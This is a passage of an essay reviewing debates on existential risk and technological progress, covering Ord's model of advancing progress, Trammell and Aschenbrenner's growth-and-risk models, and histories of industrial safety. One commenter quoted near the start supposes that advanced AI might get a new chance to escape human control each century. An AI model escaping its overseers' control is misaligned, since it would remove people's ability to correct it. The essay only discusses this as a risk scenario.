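Thorstad discusses AI only in a footnote, and his critics consider this his most serious omission. The commenter Larks, replying to Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, said that AI was the main reason most people believed in a time of perils. An advanced system that reliably shared human goals might permanently prevent other catastrophes. The blogger titotal defended the omission, arguing that the claim that such a system would fix everything is unproven and would need its own paper. Titotal calculated that if AI permanently halved a 20% risk, the value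 of the future would rise only from 4v to 9v. Another commenter thought AI might have a new chance to escape human control every century.

Wei Dai, also replying to Harris, asked what could keep the risk at 10% per century forever. Once civilisation had developed nearly every feasible technology, it could build defences against all known dangers and would no longer have to fear new inventions. Wei Dai guessed at perhaps a 20% chance of some threat that had no defence, or none that anyone would pay for. The argument is a good reason to doubt that the risk would stay constant. But the defences would include a surveillance system that worked for an extremely long time, and people who feared its abuse might refuse to build it.

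The uncertainty about the hazard rate also weakens Thorstad's conclusion. Suppose there is only a 5% chance of a time of perils that lasts two centuries and gives way to a risk of 0.01% per century. Otherwise the risk stays at 20%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth

0.05 × 160v + 0.95 × 0.1v ≈ 8.1v,

about 80 times as much as in the simple model. To keep his conclusion, Thorstad would need good reason to think the hypothesis very improbable, and showing that its supporters have not proved it is not enough. The result depends just as heavily on how safe the later world is. A risk of 0.01% per century is slightly below the likely upper bound on natural extinction risk, so if the true natural risk is close to that bound, even a civilisation that had eliminated every human-made danger would also need some protection from natural ones.

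## What it is worth to bring all progress forward by a year

Cowen and Bostrom both count faster progress as a benefit but differ over how much it matters compared with survival. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, a short paper from June 2024, Ord questioned whether faster progress is always a benefit. He argued that bringing all progress forward could leave humanity worse off overall, depending on what eventually ends its history.

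### Shifting the curve

Ord pictures the future as a curve of well-being over time, where the area under the curve is the total value of the future. He then imagines a burst of progress that puts everything a year ahead of where it would have been, including science, the economy, population, culture and moral norms. The world we would have had in 2050 arrives in 2049, and the whole curve moves one year to the left. If the curve slopes upward, people in each later year are better off than they would otherwise have been.

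In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the chapter that sets out the mathematics, Ord guesses that bringing all progress forward by a year might take the equivalent of a year's work by everyone now alive. Even an unusually effective project would more plausibly gain days, and a gain of one day is worth about 1/365 as much as a gain of a year.

The usual economic case for progress stops at the upward slope. But humanity's future will end some day, and Ord asks whether the end moves too. Let v₀ be well-being per year now and v₁ well-being per year at the end. Moving the curve one year to the left skips the next year, which is worth about v₀. If the end stays at the same date, people get an extra year at the far end in exchange, and the change in total value is about

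v₁ − v₀.

If the end also comes a year sooner, nothing replaces the skipped year, and the change is about

−v₀.

Suppose well-being starts at 100 units a year, rises by 1 unit every year, and ends after 1,000 years, when it has reached 1,100. The whole future is then worth 600,000 units.

| Effect of a one-year advance | End stays at year 1,000 | End moves to year 999 |
|---|---|---|
| Each remaining year is 1 unit better | +1,000 | +999 |
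| The final year disappears | 0 | −1,099.5 |
| Total | +1,000 | −100.5 |

If the end also comes a year earlier, people enjoy 999 slightly better years but lose a final year worth more than all those improvements combined. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album whose songs keep getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but misses the skipped track.

Whatever the shape of the curve, there is a loss only if the present year is worth having. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a blog post replying to Ord, notes that technology may have done great net harm if the suffering of animals on factory farms counts. Someone who thinks the world currently contains more bad than good, and expects that to change, has a reason to skip ahead even if the end also comes a year sooner.

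Ord thinks economists have overlooked the problem because progress usually continues forever in their models. In such a model, bringing progress forward makes every year better, and there is no final year to lose. He likens this to a Ponzi scheme in which each year's benefits come from the next year and the debt never has to be repaid.

### Which endings would move

Ord treats the sun burning out, an asteroid strike and a supervolcanic eruption as ends to humanity that would come on the same date however fast people invent things. Faster progress could bring other ends forward. The clearest example is an invention that destroys civilisation soon after its discovery, since faster research would lead to the discovery sooner. Ord adds nuclear war, using up resources too early, and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence. Timing also matters for disasters short of extinction. If a permanent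 totalitarian regime lies ahead, the value of bringing progress forward by a year depends on whether the regime would also begin a year sooner.

Bostrom's calculation of what delay costs belongs with the fixed endings, since it assumes that an earlier start in space adds to the total.

Ord finds both kinds of ending plausible and does not say which is likelier. But progress advocates don't need even odds. If p is the chance that the end is fixed, the expected change from a one-year advance is

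p × v₁ − v₀,

which is positive whenever p is greater than v₀ ÷ v₁. In the example, that is 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. Ord gives a similar case, in which final years ten times as good as the present make a 10% chance sufficient, and he calls this a promising way to rescue the expected value of progress. The end might also move by only part of a year. In the example, the advance is worth having as long as the end comes forward by less than about 11 months.

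*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* builds on the same idea. A civilisation that lasts until an outside force ends it has probably spread across many planets, governed itself wisely and had a very long time to improve. The post argues that most of the value therefore lies in futures with a fixed end, and that people should act as if they live in one. It concedes that a self-inflicted end may be far more probable. If it were 15 times as likely, the author thinks a tenfold advantage in value would not justify speeding up.

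That concession compares the wrong quantities. If the end of the future moves with progress, the advance loses us only one year at today's level, however good that future would have become. At odds of 15 to 1 against a fixed end, p is 1/16, so the advance is worth making if the last years of a fixed-end future are more than 16 times as good as the present. They might easily be that good for a civilisation that survives until the stars burn out.

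The greater weakness is that hurrying might cause a catastrophe. The post acknowledges that fast work tends to be careless. In the example, the whole future is worth 600 times the 1,000 units gained, so an added 1 in 600 chance of immediate extinction would cancel the gain.

The odds that humanity's end date is fixed also have to be better to justify a permanent increase in the rate of progress, which is what many progress advocates want. Suppose well-being rises by 1.01 units a year instead of 1. If the end date is fixed, the gain is 5,000 units. If humanity instead reaches its end 1% sooner, around year 990, the loss is about 5,900. The expected gain therefore exceeds the expected loss only if the chance that the date is fixed is above about 54%. Ord doubts that many permanent speed-ups are available, because most breakthroughs would have come later anyway. People developed agriculture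 independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first to do it probably only brought it forward.

### If well-being levels off

Well-being will probably stop rising eventually because of physical limits, perhaps long before humanity ends. Distant generations would then live equally well whether or not progress had come a year earlier. Suppose that well-being in the example levels off at 300 after 200 years. Bringing progress forward by a year, with the date of humanity's end fixed, would then gain about 200 units instead of 1,000, and the gain would be the same if humanity lasted a million years.

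Ord thinks a plateau mainly strengthens the case for working on survival. Raising humanity's chance of surviving the present period by 1%, say from 80% to 80.8%, adds 1% to the expected value of everything that follows. That is 14 times as valuable as the one-year advance if the future lasts 1,000 years, and about 15,000 times as valuable if it lasts a million. A one-year advance can still be very valuable if the plateau is very high, for instance because people have settled billions of worlds.

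If the end moves, the advance still loses about 100 units even with levelling off. Levelling off helps only if it also stops the date of the inventions from affecting the date of the end. For example, people might survive every dangerous discovery, reach the plateau a year early, and live on until the stars burn out. The advance would then bring the climb forward without moving the end.

### If progress makes an early end less likely

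Faster progress might lengthen the future by bringing forward defences against natural disasters. Ord replies that there is little natural risk to remove, whereas technology appears to have created larger dangers. He would be delighted if someone could show that progress lengthens the future, but this would need a new argument. The historical evidence that progress has raised living standards doesn't establish that it helps humanity survive longer.

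He makes a partial exception for risk that builds up with time. If skipping a year of history also avoids that year's danger, the advance can be good even though all later dangers come sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explore this possibility in their model.

Another version of the reply is that societies need steady growth of perhaps 3–5% a year to remain stable. Ord finds this plausible, but the argument would justify faster growth if the current rate were 2% and might count against it if the rate were already 5%. It also leaves the original problem unsolved, because if progress does bring humanity's end forward, its advocates would be saying that humanity has to shorten its future to avoid collapse.

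### Discounting and impatience

Without discounting, Ord's one-year advance is a net loss of about 100 units of well-being, but a positive discount rate can turn it into a gain. At a pure time preference of 1% a year, the extra unit of well-being in each of the 999 remaining years adds up to about 100 units today. The lost final year, worth 1,100 units undiscounted, counts for only 0.05 after 1,000 years of discounting, so the advance is a net gain of about 100 units.

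Ord objects that nothing about the future has improved. People still get less well-being in total, and the sum is positive only because those who bear the loss count for almost nothing in it. He describes this as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today", and considers it far from the strong endorsement of progress that advocates want. The objection is especially awkward for Cowen, who rejects pure time preference and argues for growth because it benefits later generations.

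Discounting the future for the yearly chance of catastrophe is different from impatience, but doing so at a fixed rate doesn't answer Ord's argument. A fixed rate implies that humanity's chance of reaching any given calendar year is the same however fast technology develops, which amounts to assuming that faster progress doesn't change when humanity ends.

### People alive now

Progress advocates can also decline to argue about the far future. In their dialogue, Collier and Crawford discussed a common reaction to longtermism in progress circles, that nobody can know the distant future or influence it in a controlled way. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay that defends faster AI development and criticises Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, argues this at length. Experts still disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, and almost nobody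 would support a devastating war because of its calculated benefits over the next billion years. The essay concludes that policy should rest mainly on effects people can predict, such as better medicine and greater prosperity for those now living. Anyone who favours delay for the sake of the far future would have to show that the delay has a permanent and predictable effect.

Ord addresses this kind of reply only in a note on population ethics. His argument holds for any view on which a future with less total and less average well-being is worse. It may not hold for a view that gives weight only to people alive now, but whether progress is good would then depend on which theory of population ethics is correct, a question he calls contentious and esoteric.

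The reply works best when the danger is far away. In the example, people with 40 years left to live gain 40 units from a one-year advance and are unaffected by whether humanity ends in year 1,000 or 999. But if the advance brings a catastrophe forward from 30 years away to 29, they gain 29 units and lose a year worth about 130, which leaves them worse off by the same 100 units as before. Concern for the living therefore still requires considering dangers that could arrive within their lifetimes. The essay accepts this for AI and would support a one-year delay that cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points.

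It also means giving up the larger claim that progress now leaves all later generations better off. If nobody can predict effects beyond a few decades, progress advocates can't appeal to long-term gains any more than existential-risk scholars can appeal to long-term losses.

### What the argument leaves standing

Ord describes himself as a natural optimist and an advocate for progress, and he says he is not arguing that advancing it is bad. He argues that we cannot tell from the historical record whether a further advance would be good, because a record of rising living standards contains no information about when humanity will end. He compares a future with the same future moved earlier, rather than progress with stagnation, so people who think progress is fragile can still have good reason to protect it, even if progress eventually leads to humanity's end.

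The argument also assumes that everything advances together, which no real policy achieves. Ord is open to speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others, but he points out that if advancing everything is bad and advancing certain parts is good, then advancing the rest is probably worse than advancing everything. He would be inclined to speed up moral and institutional progress, and perhaps to delay technological, economic and scientific progress. Selective acceleration could therefore exclude much of what progress advocates want to speed up.

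He asks economists to put existential risk into their models explicitly and work out what would have to be true for faster progress to be good. Clancy had already done this for one danger, weighing the benefits of faster science for health and income against the risk that it lets more people engineer deadly viruses. He took his forecasts from a tournament in which specialists debated superforecasters, people with strong records in short-term forecasting. By his estimate, the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. With the specialists' figures, in one version of his model, faster science does more harm than good if humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of present well-being. With the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans towards, the future would have to be worth vastly more.

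## Whether faster technology raises or lowers the total risk

Economists had been working on Ord's question for some years before he put it to them. In 2019 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a summer research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, drafted *Existential Risk and Growth* under the supervision of the economist Philip Trammell. Trammell later became a co-author, and the two have rewritten the paper several times. Its main claim is that faster technological progress usually makes humanity more likely to survive.

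The claim has changed over the years. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum post in which Aschenbrenner announced the first draft, described an economy that divides its workers and scientists between consumption and safety. Under moderate assumptions, risk first rises with development and then falls as people become rich enough to pay for protection. Aschenbrenner called this an existential-risk Kuznets curve, after the similar rise and fall that economists have proposed for pollution. But catastrophe could be unavoidable if risk rose steeply with the size of the economy and research had rapidly diminishing returns.

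A 2020 working paper kept this approach. The December 2024 version has a simpler model and a stronger conclusion, that speeding up all technology together typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say instead that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, credits the January 2026 version with separating risk that builds up with time from risk that builds up with progress, a distinction that most of the argument depends on.

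### Less time at each level of danger

Suppose first that all danger is state risk and depends only on which technologies exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard rate as δ(A), where A is the overall level of technology. (Here δ is the hazard rate, not the discount term in the Ramsey rule.) Each level includes protective technologies as well as dangerous ones, so δ(A) can rise or fall as A grows. The cumulative risk is

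H = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA,

where dA/dt is the speed of progress. The integral multiplies the hazard rate at each level of technology by the time humanity spends there, and adds up the results. Moving faster along the same path shortens every stay, so H falls.

Suppose humanity spends 50 years at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, then 50 years at 0.5%, and is safe after that. Then

H = 50 × 0.001 + 50 × 0.005 = 0.30,

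and the chance of survival is e^(−0.30), or 74%. At double the speed each period lasts 25 years, H is 0.15, and the chance of survival is 86%.

People living through the faster version might not notice the improvement, because after 50 years the slower society has a 95% chance of still existing and the faster one only 86%. The faster one has by then been through the worst period. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubted that speeding up would help if the peak of risk was high and still some way off. In this model the height of the peak doesn't matter, because humanity has to cross it anyway and going faster halves the time spent there. The worry is still reasonable for anyone who cares mostly about the next few decades, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow down. It is also reasonable if progress might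 stall at the peak, since a society that hurried there and stopped would be worse off than one that never hurried.

If the hazard rate doesn't fall fast enough, H is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. A temporary acceleration can't change that, but a permanent one sometimes can. Suppose the hazard rate is 20% per century divided by A, and A starts at 1. If A grows by 1 every century, the hazard rate falls too slowly and H grows without limit. If A instead equals (1 + t)², with t in centuries, H never exceeds 0.2 and humanity has an 82% chance of lasting indefinitely.

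A permanent halt has the opposite effect, because any constant hazard rate above zero eventually brings the chance of survival to nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard rate might well be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again, and if this happened enough times, they would presumably not survive.

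"Eventually" can be a long time, though. If the society in the example stopped at the start, with a hazard rate of 0.1%, it would take 300 years to accumulate the risk it would otherwise run in 100. For those 300 years, stopping looks like the safer choice. If lasting safety can't be achieved, stopping at a low hazard rate can also give civilisation a longer expected life than moving on to a higher one.

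### How wealth could buy safety

Nothing so far explains why later technology should be any safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is that richer societies will give up more to protect themselves. They write the hazard rate as

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

- A is the level of technology, measured by how much consumption it makes possible.
- x is the share of that potential which people actually consume. They give up the rest by spending on safety or by banning risky products.
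- α is the percentage by which the hazard rate rises when A rises by 1% and x stays the same.
- β is the percentage by which the hazard rate falls when people reduce x by 1%.
- δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale of the danger.

Under the model's assumptions, α is positive, so technology makes the world more dangerous unless policy changes, and β is larger than both α and 1. Suppose α is 1, β is 2, and technology doubles. If people consume everything the technology makes possible, the hazard rate doubles. If they hold consumption at its old level, x falls to a half and the hazard rate halves, because 2 × (½)² = ½. A society can therefore become safer with each advance without reducing its consumption.

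How much safety people choose depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. This is the quantity η in the Ramsey rule, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call γ. A planner who weighs consumption against survival will, once safety is worth paying for at all, choose x so that

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v,

where C is consumption and v is the value of civilisation's future. The left side measures what people lose by giving up a small percentage of their consumption, and the right side measures what they gain from the resulting fall in risk. If γ is 2, a doubling of consumption halves the left side, so the hazard rate has to fall by at least half.

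This works only if γ is greater than 1. If γ equals 1, the hazard rate falls towards zero, but too slowly for H to stay finite, and if γ is below 1, the rate settles at a positive level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic evidence for values above 1 and use 1.5 in their simulation. But that evidence concerns ordinary economic choices, and nobody has observed what a very rich society would give up to avoid extinction.

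While people are poor, they consume everything, and the hazard rate rises as technology advances. As they grow richer, extra consumption means less to them and they have a better future to lose, so they begin to give up some consumption for safety and the hazard rate falls. In the simulation, which starts around 1949, technology grows by 2% a year and the hazard rate today is 0.1%. The hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving from today onwards is roughly 65%.

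The later part of the simulation requires people to show remarkable restraint in how much they consume. By the paper's formulas, potential consumption keeps growing by 2% a year, but actual consumption eventually grows by only 0.8%. The share that people consume then halves about every 58 years, until nearly all of the economy's potential output is spent on safety. Even so, the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4% a year.

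Progress advocates have tended to take a simpler message from the paper. *AI acceleration*, a Faster, Please! newsletter article about the 2024 version, concluded that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their result is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies. In their model, faster growth lowers risk partly because it brings severe regulation sooner.

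The benefit of hurrying is also modest. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Ord guesses that such a leap would take about ten years' work by everyone alive. A lasting increase in growth would help more, and some of the benefit would arrive early, because people who expect a better future have more reason to protect it now.

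But slow progress can be fatal even if it never stops. Suppose technology grows as a power of time, t^k, so that its yearly growth rate declines towards zero. With the simulation's values for α, β and γ, humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if k is greater than 5. This should worry progress advocates who think ideas are getting harder to find.

### When the danger lies in the invention

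Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent transition risk, the danger of the step to a new technology, by letting the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed then multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time it lasts, so the cumulative risk changes by a factor of

2^ζ × ½ = 2^(ζ−1).

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk. Humanity runs the same risks in a shorter time, as if it were drawing balls faster from Bostrom's urn. The economist Charles Jones assumes that ζ is 1 in his models of dangerous technology. If ζ is greater than 1, speed raises the total risk, because running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another. That could be true if people need the results of one experiment to make the next one safe.

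Suppose the hundred dangerous years in the earlier example also include two inventions, each with a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. At normal speed the chance of survival is

0.74 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 60%.

| Risk from each invention | Survival at normal speed | Survival at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 86% |
| 10% | 60% | 70% |
| 15%, because of haste | – | 62% |
| 20%, because of haste | – | 55% |

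Going twice as fast is still safer if haste raises the risk of each invention from 10% to 15%. The two speeds are equally safe if the risk rises to about 16.5%, and going faster is more dangerous if it rises to 20%. Which speed is safer therefore depends on how much carelessness haste causes, and nobody has measured that for the technologies that matter most.

Good policy can make speed safer here too. In the model, once people are sacrificing consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk if ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, that limit is 5. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that their formula exaggerates the savings from running experiments together. Some safety measures, such as monitoring sewage for new pathogens, protect against every laboratory at once, but others, such as protective equipment, have to be provided to each laboratory separately.

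The December 2025 version covers both kinds of risk. According to a passage from it reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, a trade-off between the two kinds of risk can put an upper limit on the safest growth rate, but that rate "remains positive" as long as any state risk exists. 2PM takes this to mean that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions.

That doesn't follow, because a positive speed can still be slower than the present one. Let s be the speed of progress relative to normal, and let ζ be 2. With two inventions that each carry a 10% risk at normal speed, the cumulative risk is

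H = 0.30 ÷ s + 0.21 × s.

The total risk is lowest when the speed of technology, s, is about 1.2 times today's, so humanity should go somewhat faster. If each invention carries a 30% risk, the second term of the total becomes 0.71 × s and the best speed falls to about 0.65, so humanity should slow down by about a third. Both speeds are above zero, and which one applies depends on whether most of the danger comes from waiting or from inventing.

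### If some technologies speed up and others don't

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's strongest results assume that everything affecting the risk moves forward together, but they also give an example in which it doesn't. In the example, safety tools and institutions improve on a fixed schedule, however fast other technology advances. The hazard rate is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x is the danger left after these improvements, which falls as 1/(1 + t)². If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows faster, as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

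Some people think AI is like this. A commenter on the 2019 draft cited Wei Dai's argument that safe advanced AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort, so slower growth would give safety work more time to catch up. The commenter also mentioned Yudkowsky's view that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people and gains more from extra computing power. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economics paper on how fast to scale up a new technology, allows for the related possibility that harms become harder to mitigate once the technology is widely used.

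Another participant answered that the resources people devote to safety matter more than the years available, since a poor and reckless society may waste any extra time. Gan's model of AI development includes both considerations. In the model, slowing down prolongs exposure to existing systems and does not change the danger of each advance, unless safety researchers use the time to make later systems safer.

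The newsletter argument for faster AI leaves out this difficulty. In its example, safe AI takes ten steps, and taking them in 5 years instead of 20 reduces exposure to danger. This is correct if the danger comes from the time spent on each step. If the danger comes from the steps themselves, or if the protective work takes 20 years however fast the systems improve, the shorter schedule gives no benefit or does harm.

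### How dangerous it would be to stand still

The case against slowing down also depends on the danger persisting when invention stops. The commenter who raised Wei Dai's argument expected that if growth halted for 1,000 years, the hazard rate would drop close to zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Starting from Ord's estimates, the commenter removed the risks from unaligned AI and unforeseen technologies and reduced the risk from engineered pandemics, which left a risk of between 0.3% and 4% per century.

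A defender of the model agreed that it was a simplification, but thought the comparison was misleading. Most of Ord's one-in-six risk comes from technologies he expects later this century, not from dangers that already exist. As an illustration rather than an estimate, the defender supposed that today's hazard rate is 1% per century, mostly from existing nuclear weapons and an unstable climate. Halting growth might then lower it only to 0.8%.

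Both people could be right. At a hazard rate of 0.8% per century, a permanent halt would still eventually end in catastrophe, but humanity would have an even chance of lasting more than 8,000 years. The choice of hazard rate makes a large practical difference for a temporary pause, such as a ten-year pause before an invention with a 10% chance of catastrophe.

| Hazard rate during the pause | Risk added by ten years of waiting | Invention risk below which the pause pays for itself |
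|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year, as in the simulation | 1% | 9.1% |
| 0.8% per century, as in the forum reply | 0.08% | 9.9% |

With the lower figure, almost any useful safety work would justify the pause. The simulation uses Stern's 0.1% for the present hazard rate and treats all of it as state risk, which makes waiting look dangerous. People who think the present world is fairly safe but the next few inventions won't be can accept the paper's mathematics and still want to slow down.

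### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad called the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils. In Harris's summary, Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's early model ties risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology, so consuming less would do little to reduce them.

In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they believe the new model is robust to this criticism. The hazard rate now rises directly with technology, and society lowers it by restricting how people use that technology. This deals with the criticism, but it leaves open whether restrictions can always stop people from doing what they know how to do.

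A forum post on possible extensions of the early model, *existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, argues that ideas in academic papers do no direct damage. A civilisation could know how to make nuclear weapons and never build any. Such restraint is less plausible with pathogens and AI systems, which are easier to make or copy. In the model's terms, β might then be no larger than α, so people could not make themselves safer without giving up consumption they already had. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that catastrophe would then be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero, and that the speed of growth would not affect its probability.

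### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, an existential-risk researcher, criticised the idea that safety comes from wealth. In a comment quoted in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, he argued that a world that had solved its coordination problems could clearly have both high consumption and very low risk. Without coordination, countries might keep funding wars and dangerous technologies for fear of being conquered, "no matter how high consumption levels are".

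Aschenbrenner apparently did not reply to Shulman directly in that discussion. Another reader asked whether safety spending might be so far below the right level that raising it would achieve more than growth, and Aschenbrenner agreed that it might. He added that even one year of slightly faster growth leaves people permanently richer, and so permanently willing to pay more for safety, while the effect of safety spending may be temporary unless it produces lasting research. Trammell suggested extending the model to compare the value of growth with that of better international coordination. The 2024 paper acknowledges that bad policy could weaken or reverse its result, and cites later work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes.

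The model can include a simple failure of governments to cooperate. Suppose each government counts only a tenth of the loss from a global catastrophe, because the other nine-tenths would fall on foreigners. With the simulation's parameter values and the same future at stake, each government would accept a hazard rate about six times as high at any given level of technology. That would be very bad for humanity's prospects, but the hazard rate would still fall as the world became richer.

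Shulman's point about fear is harder to reconcile with the model, in which people become safer as they grow richer because they value additional consumption less. Being stronger than a rival does not lose its value in the same way, since a rich country has at least as much to lose from conquest as a poor one. If countries adopt dangerous technology for military advantage, growth gives them all more to spend on it and may not make any of them more willing to stop.

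Rivals sometimes restrain themselves anyway. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that want only profits but would both be ruined by a disaster. Safety improves at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading company's technology is ahead of safety. When this risk is low enough, the companies always race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one company would do better by changing its behaviour, and the leader may instead wait for safety to catch up. Between these levels, either outcome is possible.

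Faster safety progress and more patient companies both make restraint easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a company that can hide its latest systems can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh do not list greater wealth among the conditions that favour restraint, which supports Shulman. But the companies in their model can reach restraint without a government or a treaty, so the coordination he asks for may not require solving world politics.

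## Whether safety comes from technological progress

The growth models assume that richer people will give up some consumption to protect themselves. Crawford makes the related historical claim that safety is part of progress, and that scientists, engineers and institutions have produced it through the same kind of work that gave people brighter light and faster transport.

### Crawford's account of safety

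Crawford sketched his view in "Towards a philosophy of safety", an essay in the 2022 Roots of Progress newsletter *What happened to the idea of progress?*. People want safe lives, so a safer technology is a better one, just as a cheaper or faster one is. Crawford counts clinical trials as pharmaceutical progress, even though they delay new drugs, because patients want drugs that work and will not poison them. Safety can conflict with speed or cost, but some inventions improve everything at once. The light bulb, for example, was brighter than a gas lamp and less likely to start a fire.

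Crawford does not think safety arrives by itself, or that inventions are enough. In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, a chapter of his book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, he credits seat belts and divided highways with making roads safer, but also driver's licences and campaigns against drunk driving.

The claim that safety comes from technological progress is partly true by definition. If every gain in safety counts as progress, safety can conflict with speed but never with progress, and someone who wants to slow AI down could call the delay progress too. The factual question is whether faster science and growth have made people safer, and how.

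### Four dangers since 1900

Long-run figures for four familiar dangers support Crawford.

| Danger | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | US deaths per 100,000 people per year | 797 (1900) | 36 (1980) |
| Natural disasters | Deaths worldwide per year | about 500,000 (1920s average) | about 50,000 (2010s average) |
| Steel making | US injuries per million hours worked | 44.1 (1910–13) | 11.7 (1937–39) |
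| Flying | Risk of death per passenger boarding, worldwide | 1 in 350,000 (1968–77) | 1 in 13.7 million (2018–22) |

The disease figures come from a 1999 study by Gregory Armstrong, Laura Conn and Robert Pinner, and the disaster averages from Our World in Data. The steel figures come from *History of Workplace Safety in the United States* by the economist Mark Aldrich, a former workplace safety investigator. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-author calculated the risk of flying.

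These improvements can reverse. The American death rate from infectious disease rose to 63 per 100,000 in 1995, partly because of AIDS. The disaster averages depend heavily on a few enormous droughts and floods, so the history of one country is easier to interpret. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh, and another in 1991 killed about 140,000. A comparably strong storm in 2007 killed about 3,400. By then Bangladesh had built shelters and a warning system, although it was still poor.

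### Electricity and cars

Fire insurers expected electricity to prevent fires, because it replaced candles and oil lamps, but they suffered heavy losses in buildings they had thought safe. Some suspected arson. By the early 1890s they had traced the losses to faulty products and installations, such as exposed wiring. The insurers then sponsored Underwriters' Laboratories, which tested appliances, inspected factories and put its label on products that passed. When its engineers tested a toaster meant to sell for ten cents, flames enveloped it within six minutes. By 1923 the organisation had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance.

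In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, Crawford suggested that people pass through "peaks of vulnerability" when one technology creates risk and later technology reduces it. His example was American road deaths, which reached about 54,600 in 1972 and fell to about 32,500 in 2011. They rose again to about 43,000 by 2021, so even a long decline can partly reverse. Crawford thought humanity might now be near a similar peak of existential risk. The Kuznets-curve model is meant to explain this rise and fall in risk.

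### How factories became safer

Factories also became more dangerous before they became safer. Machines had exposed gears and belts, and one worker's mistake could kill another. *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, Crawford's Roots of Progress essay on the history of factory safety, cites Aldrich's estimate that each additional horsepower per worker raised the American injury rate by as much as 3% between 1869 and 1927.

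Wealth alone did not make coal mining safer. In the early 1890s, 2.5 of every 1,000 American bituminous coal miners died at work each year, and a decade later the figure was 3.5. Over the same period, the British rate fell from 1.6 to 1.3. American coal lay near the surface and was cheap, so companies used methods that raised both output per worker and the death rate. Accidents also cost employers little. Around 1900, only about half of fatally injured workers or their families received any compensation, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

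Inventions improved safety most where they also saved money. Railway workers had to step between moving wagons to couple them and ride on top to work the brakes. Automatic couplers and air brakes made both jobs less dangerous and also raised productivity, so companies began installing them after 1888, and Congress required them in 1893. Between 1889 and 1901, the death rate among train crews fell by 55% for coupling and 38% for braking.

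Liability law gave employers a broader reason to prevent accidents. A 1908 federal law raised the cost to a railway of a worker's death from perhaps $200 to $2,000. Between 1911 and 1921, 44 states passed workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay a fixed amount for each injury regardless of fault. Large firms hired safety engineers, who fitted guards to machines and trained workers to use them. Fishback and Kantor argue in *A Prelude to the Welfare State* that compensation laws succeeded because labour, management and insurers all backed them.

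Manufacturing injuries fell from 24.2 per million hours in 1926 to 14.9 in 1939. Aldrich attributes the improvement to safety work encouraged by higher accident costs, but also to electric motors, better lighting and lower staff turnover. Crawford reports that Aldrich estimated in his book that safety technology and practices alone cut injury rates by 3.7% a year from 1926 to 1945, or by about half in total. The rate fell by only 23% over those years, to 18.6, because the war brought in many inexperienced workers. Aldrich's estimate implies that it would have risen to about 38 without the safety work.

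No similar estimate separates the effect of liability law from that of the inventions it encouraged. The law also did not work everywhere. Small firms often paid the same insurance premium however many accidents they had. Fishback found in earlier research that fatal accidents in coal mines rose where states adopted compensation, possibly because miners took less care when they knew they would be compensated. Miners worked in separate rooms underground, where managers could not easily supervise them.

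Crawford's main comparison is unreliable. He reports that deaths in iron and steel fell from about 220 per 100,000 workers in 1907 to 26.3 in 2019, but the later figure is for people who erect steel structures, not people who make steel. The longer record is also less encouraging than the years before the Second World War. In 1970 the manufacturing injury rate was 15.2, slightly higher than in 1939, although American income per person had more than doubled. Rising injury rates in the 1960s led Congress to set up a federal safety agency in 1970, and Aldrich judges that such agencies have on balance contributed to the later decline.

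### What reduced infectious disease

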